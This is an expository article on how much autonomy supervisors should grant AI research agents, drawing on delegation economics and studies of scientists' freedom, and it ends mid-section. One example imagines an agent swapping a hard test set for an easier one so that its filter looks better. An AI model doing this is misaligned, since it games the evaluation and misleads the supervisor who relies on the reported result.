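# How much autonomy to give research agents under human supervision

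## What a supervisor decides and why it affects output

A research agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that carries out research tasks over many steps. It can search for and read papers, write and run programs, and use the results to decide what to try next. The supervisor is the person who sets the task and is responsible for the result. Autonomy is the share of decisions that the worker, human or AI, makes without the supervisor's instruction or approval.

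Heads of industrial laboratories, thesis advisers and research managers had to decide how much autonomy to give human workers long before AI systems could do any research, and economists have written formal models of the problem. A supervisor who grants too little autonomy wastes what the worker knows and spends the day on small decisions. If the supervisor grants too much, the worker may produce a great deal that is wrong or that nobody asked for. The best amount depends on the task, the worker, and how easily the supervisor can find and correct mistakes.

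### The decisions inside one project

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a new way of filtering training text makes a language model (an AI system that produces text) better at answering science questions. She gives the job to a research agent, which has to write the filter, train one copy of the model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, give both the same test, and report the difference.

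The agent has to make decisions that the assignment leaves open. It has to choose how large the models should be and how many times to repeat each training run, since chance alone makes runs differ. If a run crashes halfway, the agent has to decide whether it may use the partial result. If the filter helps on one test and hurts on another, it has to decide which result to put in the summary.

These are all decisions about how to answer a question that someone else has set. Lotte Bailyn, who studied careers in industrial laboratories, called this freedom operational autonomy, as distinct from strategic autonomy, the freedom to choose the question or goal. An agent with strategic autonomy could drop the filter and study the order in which the model sees its training text, because that looked more promising. In *Autonomy in the industrial R&D lab* (1984), Bailyn argued that technical staff should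 start with more operational than strategic autonomy, and that their operational autonomy should grow fairly quickly, followed by their strategic autonomy. She thought most laboratories did nearly the reverse, claiming to let staff choose their problems and then controlling how they worked on them. Her data were preliminary, but the distinction is still used.

The two kinds are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Even a choice that looks operational, such as which test to use, can change what the project is about. This happens if an agent swaps the science questions for an easier set because the filter does badly on the hard ones. A supervisor who wants to hand over only the means therefore has to decide which of them are part of the research question.

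A supervisor can use instructions, per-action approval and review. She gives instructions before the work starts, for example: "use this test, repeat every run five times, discard crashed runs". Instructions take her time only once, but they cover only the decisions she foresaw. Under per-action approval, a person must consent to each action before the agent takes it. This also covers decisions she didn't foresee, and it can stop a mistake before it does harm, but work halts at every request and somebody has to read them all. With review, she inspects work already done and can correct it. The review interval is the amount of work done between two reviews. If the agent lets test questions leak into the training text on Monday and the supervisor looks on Friday, she loses a week of comparisons.

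The best interval therefore depends on the error rate per hour, λ, which is the chance per hour of work that a piece that has been correct so far goes wrong. It also depends on the supervisor's review capacity, which is how much work she can inspect properly in a given time. An intervention is any correction, clarification or stop by a person while the agent is working, whichever instrument led to it.

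### What counts as output

A sensible measure for comparing arrangements is productivity, meaning usable results per unit of total cost, including the cost of the supervisor's time. A result is usable if it answers the question and another person can rely on it. A finding of no effect, such as "The filter makes no difference", is also usable if the comparison behind it is sound.

Counts of papers, lines of code or experiments are easier to collect, but they can be misleading. A researcher can split a single finding into three papers. Code that an agent writes raises the line count but also creates years of maintenance work for someone. A single leak of test questions can invalidate twenty experiments.

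An invented example shows how an agent can run many more experiments yet produce fewer usable results per dollar. Suppose that under close direction an agent runs 6 experiments, of which 4 are usable, on $200 of computing and 10 hours of the supervisor's time at $100 an hour. That is 4 usable results for $1,200, or 3.3 per $1,000. Under loose direction the agent runs 30 experiments on $600 of computing, but only 5 are usable, and the supervisor spends 14 hours finding out which. That is 5 usable results for $2,000, or 2.5 per $1,000. The number of experiments has risen fivefold, while productivity has fallen by a quarter. If good checks let the supervisor sort the same 30 experiments in 4 hours, the total cost drops to $1,000, and loose direction yields 5 usable results per $1,000, well above the 3.3 under close direction.

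Firms tend to leave a supervisor's hours out of a project's costs because nobody bills for them. In their theory of delegation, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) treat the time and attention of the person in charge as a scarce resource without a price. They conclude that headquarters should require a higher expected return from projects it runs itself than from projects it delegates.

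### Initiative against control

The same paper gives the standard economic explanation of why delegating decisions can raise output. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. If a supervisor knows little about the options and the worker knows a lot, she usually does best to accept the worker's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The worker then has real authority, although the supervisor keeps the formal right to decide.

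In the model a supervisor and a worker (economists say "principal" and "agent", a usage unrelated to AI agents) look for one project to carry out among several that seem alike at the start, some of them bad. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The ingredients are these:

- E is the chance that the supervisor finds out, and e the chance that the worker does. A higher chance costs more effort.
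- B is what the supervisor gains from her favourite project. If the worker's favourite goes ahead instead, she gets on average only a fraction α of B.
- b is what the worker gains from his favourite, in interesting work or career prospects. If hers goes ahead instead, he gets a fraction β of b.

Suppose she keeps the final word. With probability E she knows what she wants and does it. Otherwise, with probability 1 − E, she depends on him, and if he has found something she accepts it. Before the cost of her effort her expected gain is

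EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The worker's knowledge matters only in the cases where she has none. The more she investigates, the less reason he has to. If she gives him the decision for good, his knowledge settles the matter whenever he has it, so he works harder to get it, and her expected gain becomes

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

What she gives up is the set of cases in which both of them know and they disagree.

As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the supervisor's chance of knowing is fixed at E = 0.5, β is 0.6, b is 1, and the worker's effort e costs him e²/2. He then finds out half the time if she can overrule him and 70% of the time if she cannot. When their aims differ a good deal (α = 0.6), she gets 0.65 of B by keeping the decision and 0.57 by delegating it. When they nearly agree (α = 0.9), she gets 0.725 by keeping it and 0.78 by delegating it. The worker's extra initiative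 is the same in both cases, so whether she benefits from it depends on how closely his aim matches hers.

A supervisor should therefore keep the decisions she already understands well. If her own chance of knowing the best option is at least as high as α, she does better on average when the worker has found nothing than when he has found something, so his initiative is no use to her. Aghion and Tirole expect firms to keep their core competencies for this reason. They offer only casual evidence for such predictions and acknowledge that conclusive evidence would take more thorough studies.

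The effect of closer supervision depends on the kind of task. In older economic work on monitoring, both sides know in advance what a wrong action looks like (embezzling, cheating on taxes), and closer checking makes people behave better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows at the start which project is right, and closer involvement by the supervisor makes the worker search less. Research includes both situations. Checking that an agent hasn't trained on the test questions is an example of the first, and it doesn't reduce the agent's initiative. Choosing which filter to try is an example of the second, so close involvement there may make the agent search less.

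The distinction between formal and real authority also matters when choosing a method of supervision. Per-action approval gives a supervisor formal authority over every step. But on this account, an overloaded supervisor approves many proposals she would reject if she had time to study them, so she has real authority only over the steps she can understand before approving them.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in between, called contingent delegation, that closely resembles review. The worker starts without permission, and the supervisor may look afterwards and stop the activity. Stopping is expensive, so she does it only when a lot is at stake. If halting a half-finished training run wastes $500 of computing, she will let a $100 disagreement pass but stop the run over a $5,000 one. The worker knows this, so he keeps more initiative than under prior approval, and she keeps more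 control than under full delegation.

### How a middle level can come out best

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor who becomes busier interferes less and may gain or lose as a result. They do not derive one best level of autonomy. An inverted U, in which output rises with autonomy up to a point and then falls, requires the further assumption that the losses from autonomy grow faster than the gains.

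As an illustration with invented numbers, let a be the share of decisions that the worker makes alone, from 0 to 1. Let the gains be 10a, so that each extra decision handed over brings the same benefit, and let the losses be 8a². The value of autonomy is then 10a − 8a².

| Autonomy a | Gains 10a | Losses 8a² | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
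| 0.625 | 6.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

A small increase in autonomy adds 10 to the gains and 16a to the losses, per unit of a. The two are equal at a = 10/16 = 0.625, where the value peaks at about 3.1. Full autonomy is worth 2, the same as handing over a quarter of the decisions, and no autonomy is worth 0. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a supervisor who chooses 0.5 or 0.75 loses very little.

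Losses may accelerate as a supervisor hands over more decisions. One reason is that a sensible supervisor hands over the safest decisions first, so each further one carries more risk than the last. Another is that mistakes build on each other. When the worker takes every decision in a row, nobody else can catch a wrong filter before five experiments rely on it.

But the shape is an assumption, and modest changes remove it. If the losses were 8a instead of 8a², full autonomy would be best. It would also be best if easier checking halved the losses to 4a², because the formula's peak would then lie beyond a = 1, and full autonomy would be worth 6. If the losses double to 16a², the best level drops to about 0.31 and full autonomy does harm, with a value of −6. So a supervisor has to know something about how quickly losses grow in the work at hand, because no general law gives the best level.

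### When control lowers effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the worker makes less effort under close supervision because his effort is less likely to matter. People may also make less effort simply because they dislike being controlled. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with a laboratory game. One player, the worker, holds 120 points and decides how many to pass to another, the supervisor, who starts with none. Each point passed becomes two points for the supervisor. Before the worker chooses, the supervisor can either impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different groups, or leave the worker free.

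Imposing a minimum often left the supervisor with fewer points, even though a worker who cared only about points would pass on nothing if free and exactly the minimum if not. In the groups with a minimum of 10, workers passed on about 23 points on average when the supervisor left them free and about 17.5 when she imposed the minimum. After doubling, she received around 11 fewer points when she imposed it. Most supervisors seem to have expected this and left the worker free. Workers who reacted badly mostly explained that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

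The loss shrank as the minimum rose, and at 20 points it was close to nothing, because a floor that high forces a good deal out of the least generous workers. Light control did the most harm in this game because it offended willing workers and got almost nothing extra from the rest. The game also differs greatly from work in a laboratory. The players are strangers, the work consists of giving away points, and the control carries no information. A reviewer who finds a real bug gives the worker something useful along with the scrutiny, and we can learn little from Falk and Kosfeld's result about how people respond to that.

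### Why early failure deserves patience

A supervisor who reviews work must also decide how to respond to bad results. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studied a worker who chooses in each of two periods between a conventional method with a known chance of success and a new method with an unknown chance. The new method looks worse at first, but after one success it looks better than the conventional one.

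In another example with invented numbers, the conventional filter succeeds half the time. The new one is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80% of the time, or useless, so a first try has a 40% chance of success. A worker who stays with the conventional filter can expect one success in two periods. A worker who tries the new one first can expect 0.4 successes in the first period. If that try works, the new filter must be the good kind, and the second try succeeds 80% of the time. If it fails, the worker goes back to the conventional filter and its 50%. The total is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02, slightly more than one. Manso's general condition implies that trying the new filter is worthwhile here as long as its first-try chance is at least about 38%. The worker learns enough from the first try to make up for its likely failure, and the information would make up for more if it could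 be used in further periods or by colleagues.

The better plan therefore fails at the first step 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the worse plan. If the supervisor sees only successes and failures, and not which method the worker used, then rewarding early success or taking autonomy away after an early failure pushes the worker towards the conventional method. Manso shows that the cheapest scheme for getting the new method tried pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second, so that someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is very unlikely to succeed, the scheme can even pay for early failure, because failing is then better evidence that the worker tried the new method than two successes would be.

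The threat of dismissal deters both idling and trying anything new, and which effect is larger depends on how burdensome each method is for the worker. The supervisor's patience also has to be credible. If she can make promises only one period at a time, she has to pay more to get the new method tried, and in some cases cannot get it tried at all. Timely feedback helps exploration because the worker needs it to know when to abandon the new method. Frequent review is therefore compatible with tolerance of failure, as long as early reviews inform the worker rather than grade him.

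Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the central claim in a laboratory experiment in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*. Participants whose pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more and were more likely to discover a novel strategy. The argument relies on the supervisor not seeing what the worker did. A supervisor who can read a full record of the work can tell an honest attempt at the new method from idleness, so she has less need to infer the difference from results.

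### Freedom early, direction late

Tolerance makes the most sense early in a line of work. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) made a related argument about freedom in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*. They model research as a chain of stages that pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical route, which may complete the stage, or an alternative, which he might enjoy more but which does not advance the chain. A university lets the scientist choose, while a firm's owner makes the choice for him and always picks the practical route. Because scientists value the choice, the firm has to pay them extra to give it up.

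Direction therefore raises the chance of success but requires higher wages. It is worthwhile if pV is greater than z, where p is the chance that a scientist on the practical route completes the stage, V is the value of completing it, and z is how much a scientist dislikes being made to take the route he would not have chosen. How often scientists would choose another route if left alone does not affect this condition, because a higher frequency raises the benefit of direction and the wage premium in the same proportion.

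V, the value of completing a stage, grows as the chain nears its end. In the paper's example, a drug is worth $10 billion after ten stages. At the last stage, salaries are trivial compared with that sum, so every scientist should be working on the task. At the first stage, with perhaps one chance in a thousand that the other nine will all succeed, completing the stage is worth about $10 million. It then starts to matter that a free scientist earns $100,000 and a directed one $200,000. In this model, it therefore never pays to direct the early stages and free the later ones, however the odds of success vary from stage to stage.

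The drug example requires a larger team than the one described, though. If one scientist could finish the first stage in a year, direction would cost an extra $100,000, which would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by at least one percentage point. The wage bill determines whether direction is worthwhile only when a stage takes many scientist-years or has poor odds of success.

A second, more careful example has eight stages, each with as many scientists as are worth hiring. The best plan gives scientists freedom in the first three stages and directs them in the last five, and the project succeeds with probability 0.078. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the probability falls to 0.044, because the firm pays a higher wage and so hires too few scientists for work that is unlikely to succeed. Aghion and colleagues put the observed wage gap at 20–30%, which they concede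 is not enormous.

The paper's stronger argument for early freedom may be a later one, that the alternative route can open a new line of research. Suppose a firm owns an idea with two possible uses. One is two stages from a product, and the other is five stages away but ultimately worth more. At the wages it has to pay, the firm may put all its scientists on the nearer use and ignore the other. Scientists free to choose their own projects would spread across both.

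Applied to the filter project, the argument suggests giving a worker freedom while the question is still "what might improve this model?" and directing him closely once it becomes "does this filter work well enough to use?". This freedom is what Bailyn calls strategic autonomy, but here the amount granted depends on the stage of the project, whereas she based it on the stage of the worker's career.

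### Three channels

In these models, autonomy affects output in three ways. The first is by letting the worker use local knowledge. He sees things the supervisor does not, such as an odd dip in the training curve or a test question with a wrong answer key, and can act on them at once if he does not need permission. This effect is strong when the supervisor knows little and disappears when she knows as much as the worker.

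The second channel is motivation, which covers the worker who searches harder because his findings will count, the player who gives less after the other has shown distrust, and the scientist who accepts a lower salary to keep his freedom. In *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development*, Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020) looked for the first two channels, better decisions and greater effort, in real industrial projects. They reasoned that as a project's resources grow, one channel would give firms a reason to grant more autonomy and the other a reason to grant less. They found a U-shaped relation between resources and autonomy, which they take as suggestive evidence that both channels are at work. All the evidence for the motivation channel comes from people, so it may not carry over to AI systems.

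Autonomy lowers output through the third channel, divergence from the supervisor's aim. A worker with more freedom has more room to pursue something the supervisor didn't want. In the economic models, this happens because their interests differ. The textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation* describes the usual form of this difference in industry, where scientists' goals tend to follow scientific values and the organisation's goals follow profit. But a worker can also diverge without any conflict of interest. If he misunderstands which test matters, he will optimise for the wrong one in good faith, and the more decisions he makes before anyone checks, the further he will move from the supervisor's aim.

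## Studies of scientists given more or less freedom

The models don't give the size of each of these effects, so a laboratory head can't use them to work out whether she would get more out of her scientists by loosening her control. Since the 1960s, researchers have looked for the answer in interviews, surveys of laboratories, records of single projects and the terms on which funders support scientists.

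Scientists tend to think that freedom helps. In *Creativity in the R&D Laboratory* (1987), Teresa Amabile and Stanley Gryskiewicz reported on interviews with 120 research and development (R&D) scientists, who named freedom as a main aid to creativity. They meant above all the freedom to decide how to reach a project's goals, which Bailyn calls operational autonomy. One scientist praised a company where a division might have five or six projects under way, two or three of real interest to the firm and the rest long shots. He said the long shots sometimes proved the most productive in the long run.

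Interviews of this kind can show what scientists value, but they are weak evidence about output. People are more likely to remember the long shots that succeeded than the ones that failed, and a supervisor can't learn from "sometimes" how many failed for each success. Scientists may also credit their freedom for a good result that owed as much to luck or an easy problem.

### Able people get more freedom

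Comparing the output of free scientists with that of closely directed ones can't show on its own whether freedom helps, because laboratory heads don't hand out freedom at random. A sensible head gives most of it to people who have already done good work, so free scientists will look more productive even if freedom has no effect.

Suppose a laboratory has ten scientists whose output doesn't depend on how much freedom they have. Five are strong and produce 6 usable results a year, and the other five produce 3. The head lets four of the strong scientists and one of the weaker ones work without direction, and directs the rest. The free group averages (4 × 6 + 3)/5 = 5.4 results and the directed group (6 + 4 × 3)/5 = 3.6. A visitor who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that freedom raises output by half.

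The bias can also run the other way, making freedom look harmful when it isn't the cause. A head may stop directing a scientist because she has given up on him, or a scientist who is short of ideas may prefer to work where nobody asks questions. Output may also come first, when a run of good papers earns a scientist the right to choose his next project.

Random assignment would deal with all of this, but few laboratories would agree to it. The next best method is to follow scientists before and after their freedom changes and compare them with others who had similar records at the start.

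### 1,300 scientists in eleven laboratories

*Scientists in Organizations* (1966), a survey by Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews, is still the classic source on the subject, although they did neither of these things. The survey showed a more interesting pattern than selection alone would predict. The organisational psychologist Rensis Likert described this pattern in detail in a chapter of Rosenthal's *Public Science Policy and Administration* (1973), quoting at length from a paper Pelz published in *Science* in 1967.

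Pelz and Andrews studied 1,300 scientists and engineers in eleven R&D laboratories and measured each person's performance in four ways. Panels of colleagues judged each person's contribution to the field over the past five years and overall usefulness to the organisation. The other two measures were the number of published papers (for engineers, patents and patent applications) and the number of unpublished reports over the same five years.

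Pelz and Andrews measured independence partly with an index of how far a person drew his motivation from his own ideas. The index combined self-reports of stimulation from his own previous work, stimulation from his curiosity, and desire for freedom to follow his own ideas. They correlated it with the four performance measures separately for each category of staff, which gave 36 correlations. Of these, 25 were +0.10 or above and none were negative. Pelz called this one of the most stable trends in the analysis.

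The trend is consistent but may be small. With a correlation of 0.10, a scientist in the more independent half of their category has about a 53% chance of being in the more productive half, compared with 50% by chance. The index also measures what scientists want and what motivates them, which can differ from what their supervisors allow, so a scientist under tight control could still score high.

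Pelz and Andrews also asked who had influenced each person's choice of technical goals, which is closer to what a supervisor would mean by autonomy. They sorted the answers into four sources: the person himself, his immediate supervisor, his colleagues or subordinates, and higher executives or clients. They counted a source if it had at least 10% of the weight in the decision. Both PhD scientists and engineers performed well when all four sources had some say and the person could also influence the main decision-makers.

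That result is evidence against goals that a scientist sets entirely alone and against goals that others set for him, but it doesn't show that goals should be decided by committee or that the four sources should have equal weight. A source counted if it had at least 10% of the weight, so a scientist could hold 70% himself, leave 10% to each of the other three, and still be in the group with four sources.

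Performance fell at high autonomy particularly in the most loosely coordinated departments, where the most autonomous people were ineffective. Autonomy was an asset in departments with moderately tight coordination. In a later paper, Andrews and George Farris repeated that scientists and engineers were especially likely to perform poorly if they combined high autonomy with loose coordination.

Pelz's explanation was that a loose department lets an autonomous person withdraw from everything that might challenge him. He can keep to the problems and methods he already knows, and nobody brings him new ones. Autonomous people had more variety in their work under moderate coordination. Pelz suggested, while acknowledging that he was speculating, that they had to face problems that mattered to the organisation and could use their freedom to find the best solutions.

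In the filter project, the isolated worker would pick his own question, run his own tests and never have to show anyone a result. The one who does well would also choose his methods, but the people who will use the model would keep telling him what it gets wrong.

Andrews and Farris suggested that a free person in a loose department probably feels less pressure than most, and may do badly for lack of stimulation. It doesn't follow that such a person needs deadlines. In a study by Hall and Lawler that Andrews and Farris cite, time pressure was by far the most widely felt pressure in the laboratories, but it wasn't significantly related to performance. Some other pressures were related to how managers rated their laboratories.

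### Does the selection problem explain the pattern?

In the loosest departments, the most autonomous scientists looked worst. Department heads giving more freedom to abler scientists can't explain this, because that would make the most autonomous scientists look best. It may explain the positive relation between autonomy and performance in the better coordinated departments, so the negative relation is harder to dismiss than the positive one.

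But the opposite kind of selection could produce this result. A department that coordinates nothing doesn't need to judge scientists before leaving them alone, and those who have stopped producing may drift into isolation there. Pelz and Andrews measured performance over the five years before the survey, so they couldn't tell whether isolation led to poor work or poor work to isolation.

Two of the four measures depended on the opinion of colleagues. Colleagues know less about the work of scientists who keep to themselves, and may have rated them lower for that reason. Counts of papers and reports avoid this bias, though they have their usual faults.

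Selection is also a plausible explanation for some of the survey's other results. PhD scientists did their best work when they spent about a quarter of their time on teaching or administration rather than all of it on technical work. Those with two or three areas of specialisation did better than those with one. Pelz attributed both results to the benefits of variety, but laboratories offer teaching and management to people who have already succeeded, and scientists with strong records get invited into neighbouring fields. Giving a struggling scientist committee work would therefore probably not improve their research.

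In both research-oriented and development-oriented laboratories, colleagues judged PhD scientists most effective when they spent about half their technical time on research and the rest on development or technical services. Even in the development-oriented laboratories, the scientists judged most effective spent only a quarter to a third of their time on work labelled "development".

### Challenge from colleagues

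Colleagues, as well as supervisors, can keep a free scientist from drifting. Scientists and engineers in the survey did somewhat better when they differed from their colleagues in technical strategy, style of approach (one abstract, the others concrete) or career orientation, and also when they shared their colleagues' sources of motivation. To reconcile these findings, Pelz suggested that shared motives make people feel secure while technical disagreement keeps their ideas developing. He cited preliminary data from industrial groups in which the most effective teams reported both personal harmony and intellectual conflict.

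Teams could lose this with age, but older groups stayed productive if their members still preferred each other as collaborators but kept arguing about strategy. This suggests that a scientist with critical colleagues can safely be given more freedom than an equally able one who works alone. The survey didn't test that directly, and here too good scientists may seek out good critics.

The results by age fit Bailyn's view of careers fairly well. Young scientists and engineers did well if they spent a few years on one main project, while the high performers among mature scientists were more self-confident and wanted to open up broad new areas. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the results compare generations and can't show how any one person's needs changed.

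### The low end of the scale

Pelz warned about too much freedom, but Likert also collected evidence about people who had too little. Development engineers on large projects had the lowest motivation and job satisfaction of any class of employees except production workers. More than two-thirds said a competent technical assistant could do their assignments just as well, and they spent about a third of their time on such work. Two-fifths said they couldn't influence their manager or suggest better ways of doing a job. More than a quarter said they couldn't even get technical facts passed upwards.

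The last figure matters most for output. When an engineer knows that a design won't work and can't get anyone above him to listen, local knowledge is wasted, which is the first of the channels in the economic models. Likert also concluded that these engineers had observations and ideas that could have improved results significantly. However, the figures describe what engineers said about their jobs, and he did not measure how much their silence harmed the projects.

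Likert also asked R&D administrators to think of the most productive laboratory they knew well, then the least productive, and to place each on a scale of management systems. The scale ran from 1, the most authoritarian, to 4, in which groups take part in decisions and influence runs in all directions. They put the productive laboratories on the border between 3 and 4 and the unproductive ones in the middle of 2. This is weak evidence, because an administrator who thinks a laboratory is excellent is likely to remember its management favorably too.

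Likert also found, in surveys of more than twenty firms, that superiors and subordinates both reported more influence in organisations near the participative end of the scale than their counterparts did elsewhere. If he is right, a supervisor doesn't always give up influence when a scientist gains some, which complicates the idea of autonomy as a share of decisions. The supervisor and scientist may discuss which test to run, and each may change the other's mind. The survey result on goals fits this pattern, because it combines strong influence by the scientist with input from several others.

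### A comparison of one-person projects

*Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs* (1974) describes a field study that looked at output more directly. It covered 32 R&D scientists working under high or low autonomy, each on a one-person project, so results could be attributed to individuals. Development scientists with high autonomy were more gratified by their work and got on better with others than those with low autonomy. Research scientists showed no such difference. Output was generally higher on development projects than on research projects, but it didn't vary with autonomy.

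With so few people, that null result is weak. If half of the 32 worked under each condition, the study had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, about one standard deviation. That would put the average scientist in the better group ahead of roughly 84% of the other group. An effect half as large would still matter a great deal to a laboratory, and a comparison of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. The study does show that satisfaction and output don't always rise together, so if scientists are happier after a supervisor loosens control, their work hasn't necessarily improved.

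Selection affects this design too, because an able scientist may have been given both more freedom and a harder project, and the effects of the two could cancel out. A reorganisation sometimes allows a fairer comparison. If a laboratory divided one research group between its permissive former leader and a stricter new one, the two halves would be more alike than two departments picked from a survey, because their members share a history.

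But such a split changes several things at once. Half the group keeps a leader it knows, while the other half must adjust to a new one, who may differ in technical skill and temperament as well as in permissiveness. If members have any choice of leader, those who thrive on freedom will tend to stay with the old one. And with only two leaders, a gain or loss in either half can't be attributed to the amount of freedom.

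### How firms decide whom to trust

Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico addressed the selection problem by asking what leads a firm to grant autonomy. *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development* studies individual research projects and measures autonomy by the delegation of decision rights to researchers. This is better than comparing laboratories, since a firm may control one project tightly and give researchers more freedom on another. The main driver they examined is what they call project-relevant capital, the resources that make researchers more productive on a given project. In the filter example, these might include computing time, a clean collection of training text and a reliable set of tests.

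They found a U-shaped relation between resources and autonomy, with firms granting more autonomy when resources were low or high than when they were in the middle of the range. This U is easy to confuse with the inverted U, but it does not by itself show whether output rises or falls with autonomy.

Naive comparisons of output are less reliable if project-relevant capital shapes autonomy. Such capital raises productivity by definition, so autonomy and productivity will be related whether or not autonomy has any effect. An invented example shows that the error can go in either direction. Suppose projects with few resources yield 2 usable results, those with a moderate amount yield 4, and those with a lot yield 8, regardless of autonomy. Firms follow the U-shaped pattern and give more autonomy to the projects with the fewest and the most resources.

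If a sample has equal numbers of poor and rich projects, the free projects average 5 results and the controlled ones 4, so autonomy seems to help. If it has three poor projects for every rich one, the free projects average 3.5, so autonomy seems to hurt. The effect of autonomy on each kind of project is the same in both samples, and only the mix of projects differs.

Estimating that effect therefore requires comparing projects with similar resources. Even then, a manager may know things about a project that no data set contains, and may have given a team freedom because its early results looked very good. The U could also have causes other than better decisions and greater effort. For instance, a firm might leave its poorest projects alone because they aren't worth a manager's time.

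### Long funding and tolerance of failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) has the strongest design of these studies. It compared two ways of funding academic life scientists in the United States. The comparison is in effect a field test of Manso's model of tolerance for early failure, discussed above.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for renewable five-year terms while they remain at their universities. It funds the person and lets them change direction. Its first renewal review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets a period of reduced funding to adjust. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, typically funds a specified project for three to five years and is much less forgiving of poor results at renewal. Compared with NIH-funded scientists,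 those at HHMI thus mostly gain strategic autonomy and more time before anyone judges their results.

Azoulay and colleagues compared roughly 70 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with just under 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI's selection is highly competitive, so the average NIH grantee would not be a useful comparison, but these prizewinners might plausibly have been HHMI candidates themselves.

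They then estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from his record, and gave more weight to comparison scientists with a high chance. They also compared changes over time instead of levels. For example, using invented numbers, if appointees go from 2 highly cited papers a year before appointment to 4 afterwards, while the weighted comparison group goes from 2 to 2.5, the estimated effect is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 papers a year. Any fixed advantage in ability drops out because it was there both before and after.

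On this basis, HHMI appointees published about 39% more papers than they otherwise would have. The increase was larger for more highly cited papers, reaching about 96% for the most cited 1%. Appointees also produced about 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers cited less, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment. Compared with the comparison group, appointees changed topics more and used more novel keywords in their papers.

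Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that appointees were making riskier bets, as the theory of tolerance for failure predicts. But the appointees may have had more flops mostly because they published more papers. If the comparison scientists published 100 papers, with 2 hits and 10 flops, the appointees would publish 139, with about 3.9 hits and 13.5 flops. The share of hits would rise from 2% to 2.8%, but the share of flops would stay at about 10%. The change in topics is better evidence of exploration, since a scientist could publish more without changing topics.

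The old objection still applies in a narrower form. The comparison removes differences in ability that were constant or visible in the record, but a good selection panel looks for people who are about to do their best work. A candidate who told the panel about an unpublished breakthrough might have the same record as a comparison scientist who would produce nothing similar in the next five years. The method assumes that the two would have developed in parallel without HHMI. The flops are weak evidence against the idea that the panel merely picked scientists on the rise, because such scientists should have had fewer papers below their old minimum.

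Even with better selection data, we couldn't tell what caused the gain, because an appointment brings money and prestige along with freedom. Money buys equipment and staff, and may account for much of the rise in the number of papers. Prestige attracts strong students and may bring a paper more citations than it would have received under another name. To separate these effects, a funder would have to give some scientists more money on ordinary terms and others the same amount on lenient terms.

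HHMI also supervised its appointees. They presented their work to other HHMI scientists at regular meetings, and after five years a panel of experts decided whether to keep them. In this they were like the autonomous people in Pelz's moderately coordinated departments, who chose their own way forward but had to face informed colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues measured gains among scientists who were reviewed in this way, so their findings give a supervisor no reason to expect the same gains from scientists whom nobody reviews.

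## Where more autonomy stops helping

The best evidence on whether teams can have too much freedom comes from students writing business proposals. *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in a compulsory course for engineering undergraduates at a German university. The 939 students worked for 11 weeks in 310 teams, most with three members. Teams were randomly assigned different amounts of freedom, which avoids the selection problem in the laboratory surveys.

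### Choosing the idea, the team, or both

The students were in four groups, which chose their teammates, their business idea, both or neither. Those who chose their teammates had about half an hour to do it, and a bell rang every two minutes to make them talk to someone new. The researchers picked teammates at random for the others. Teams that chose their own idea had to find one that would solve a problem or add value, reach a market and bring in revenue. The other teams received one of 15 one-page problem statements.

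Even the teams given neither choice decided for themselves how to develop their proposal. A teaching assistant and an experienced entrepreneur guided every team in weekly tutorials. No team was fully directed or left entirely alone, so the experiment compares different amounts of freedom within a supervised course.

Each team produced a pitch deck, a short set of slides like those founders show to investors. Forty entrepreneurs and start-up investors judged the decks, with three scoring each one without seeing the team's names or pictures. They rated novelty, feasibility and market potential on seven-point scales, and estimated the chances that the project would succeed and that they would invite the team to a meeting. They also divided an imaginary $1 million among the decks they had read. Boss and colleagues averaged the six measures into an index.

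The table gives each group's difference from the teams that chose neither. The index is in standard deviations, and the estimates of success are in percentage points.

| What the team chose | Index, raw | Index, adjusted | Judges' estimate of success | Team's own estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teammates only | 0.05 | 0.20 | +4.5 | −6.6 |
| Idea only | 0.27 | 0.40 | +9.4 | −1.2 |
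| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 | +2.1 | +13.8 |

The adjusted figures account for differences between judges, mentors and semesters, and for the order in which judges read the decks. Choosing the idea helped in both the raw and the adjusted figures. The gain from choosing teammates is less certain, because most of it appears only after the adjustment. The adjustment matters here because each mentor taught only two of the four groups in a given semester.

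Teams that chose both their idea and their teammates scored 0.10 on the index, which chance could explain. If the effects of the two freedoms had added up, these teams would have scored about 0.60. They scored 0.30 lower than teams that chose only their idea, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance, and 0.10 lower than teams that chose only their teammates, which could easily be chance. So the experiment shows that choosing teammates hurt teams that already had their own idea, but it doesn't show that choosing an idea hurt teams that chose their teammates.

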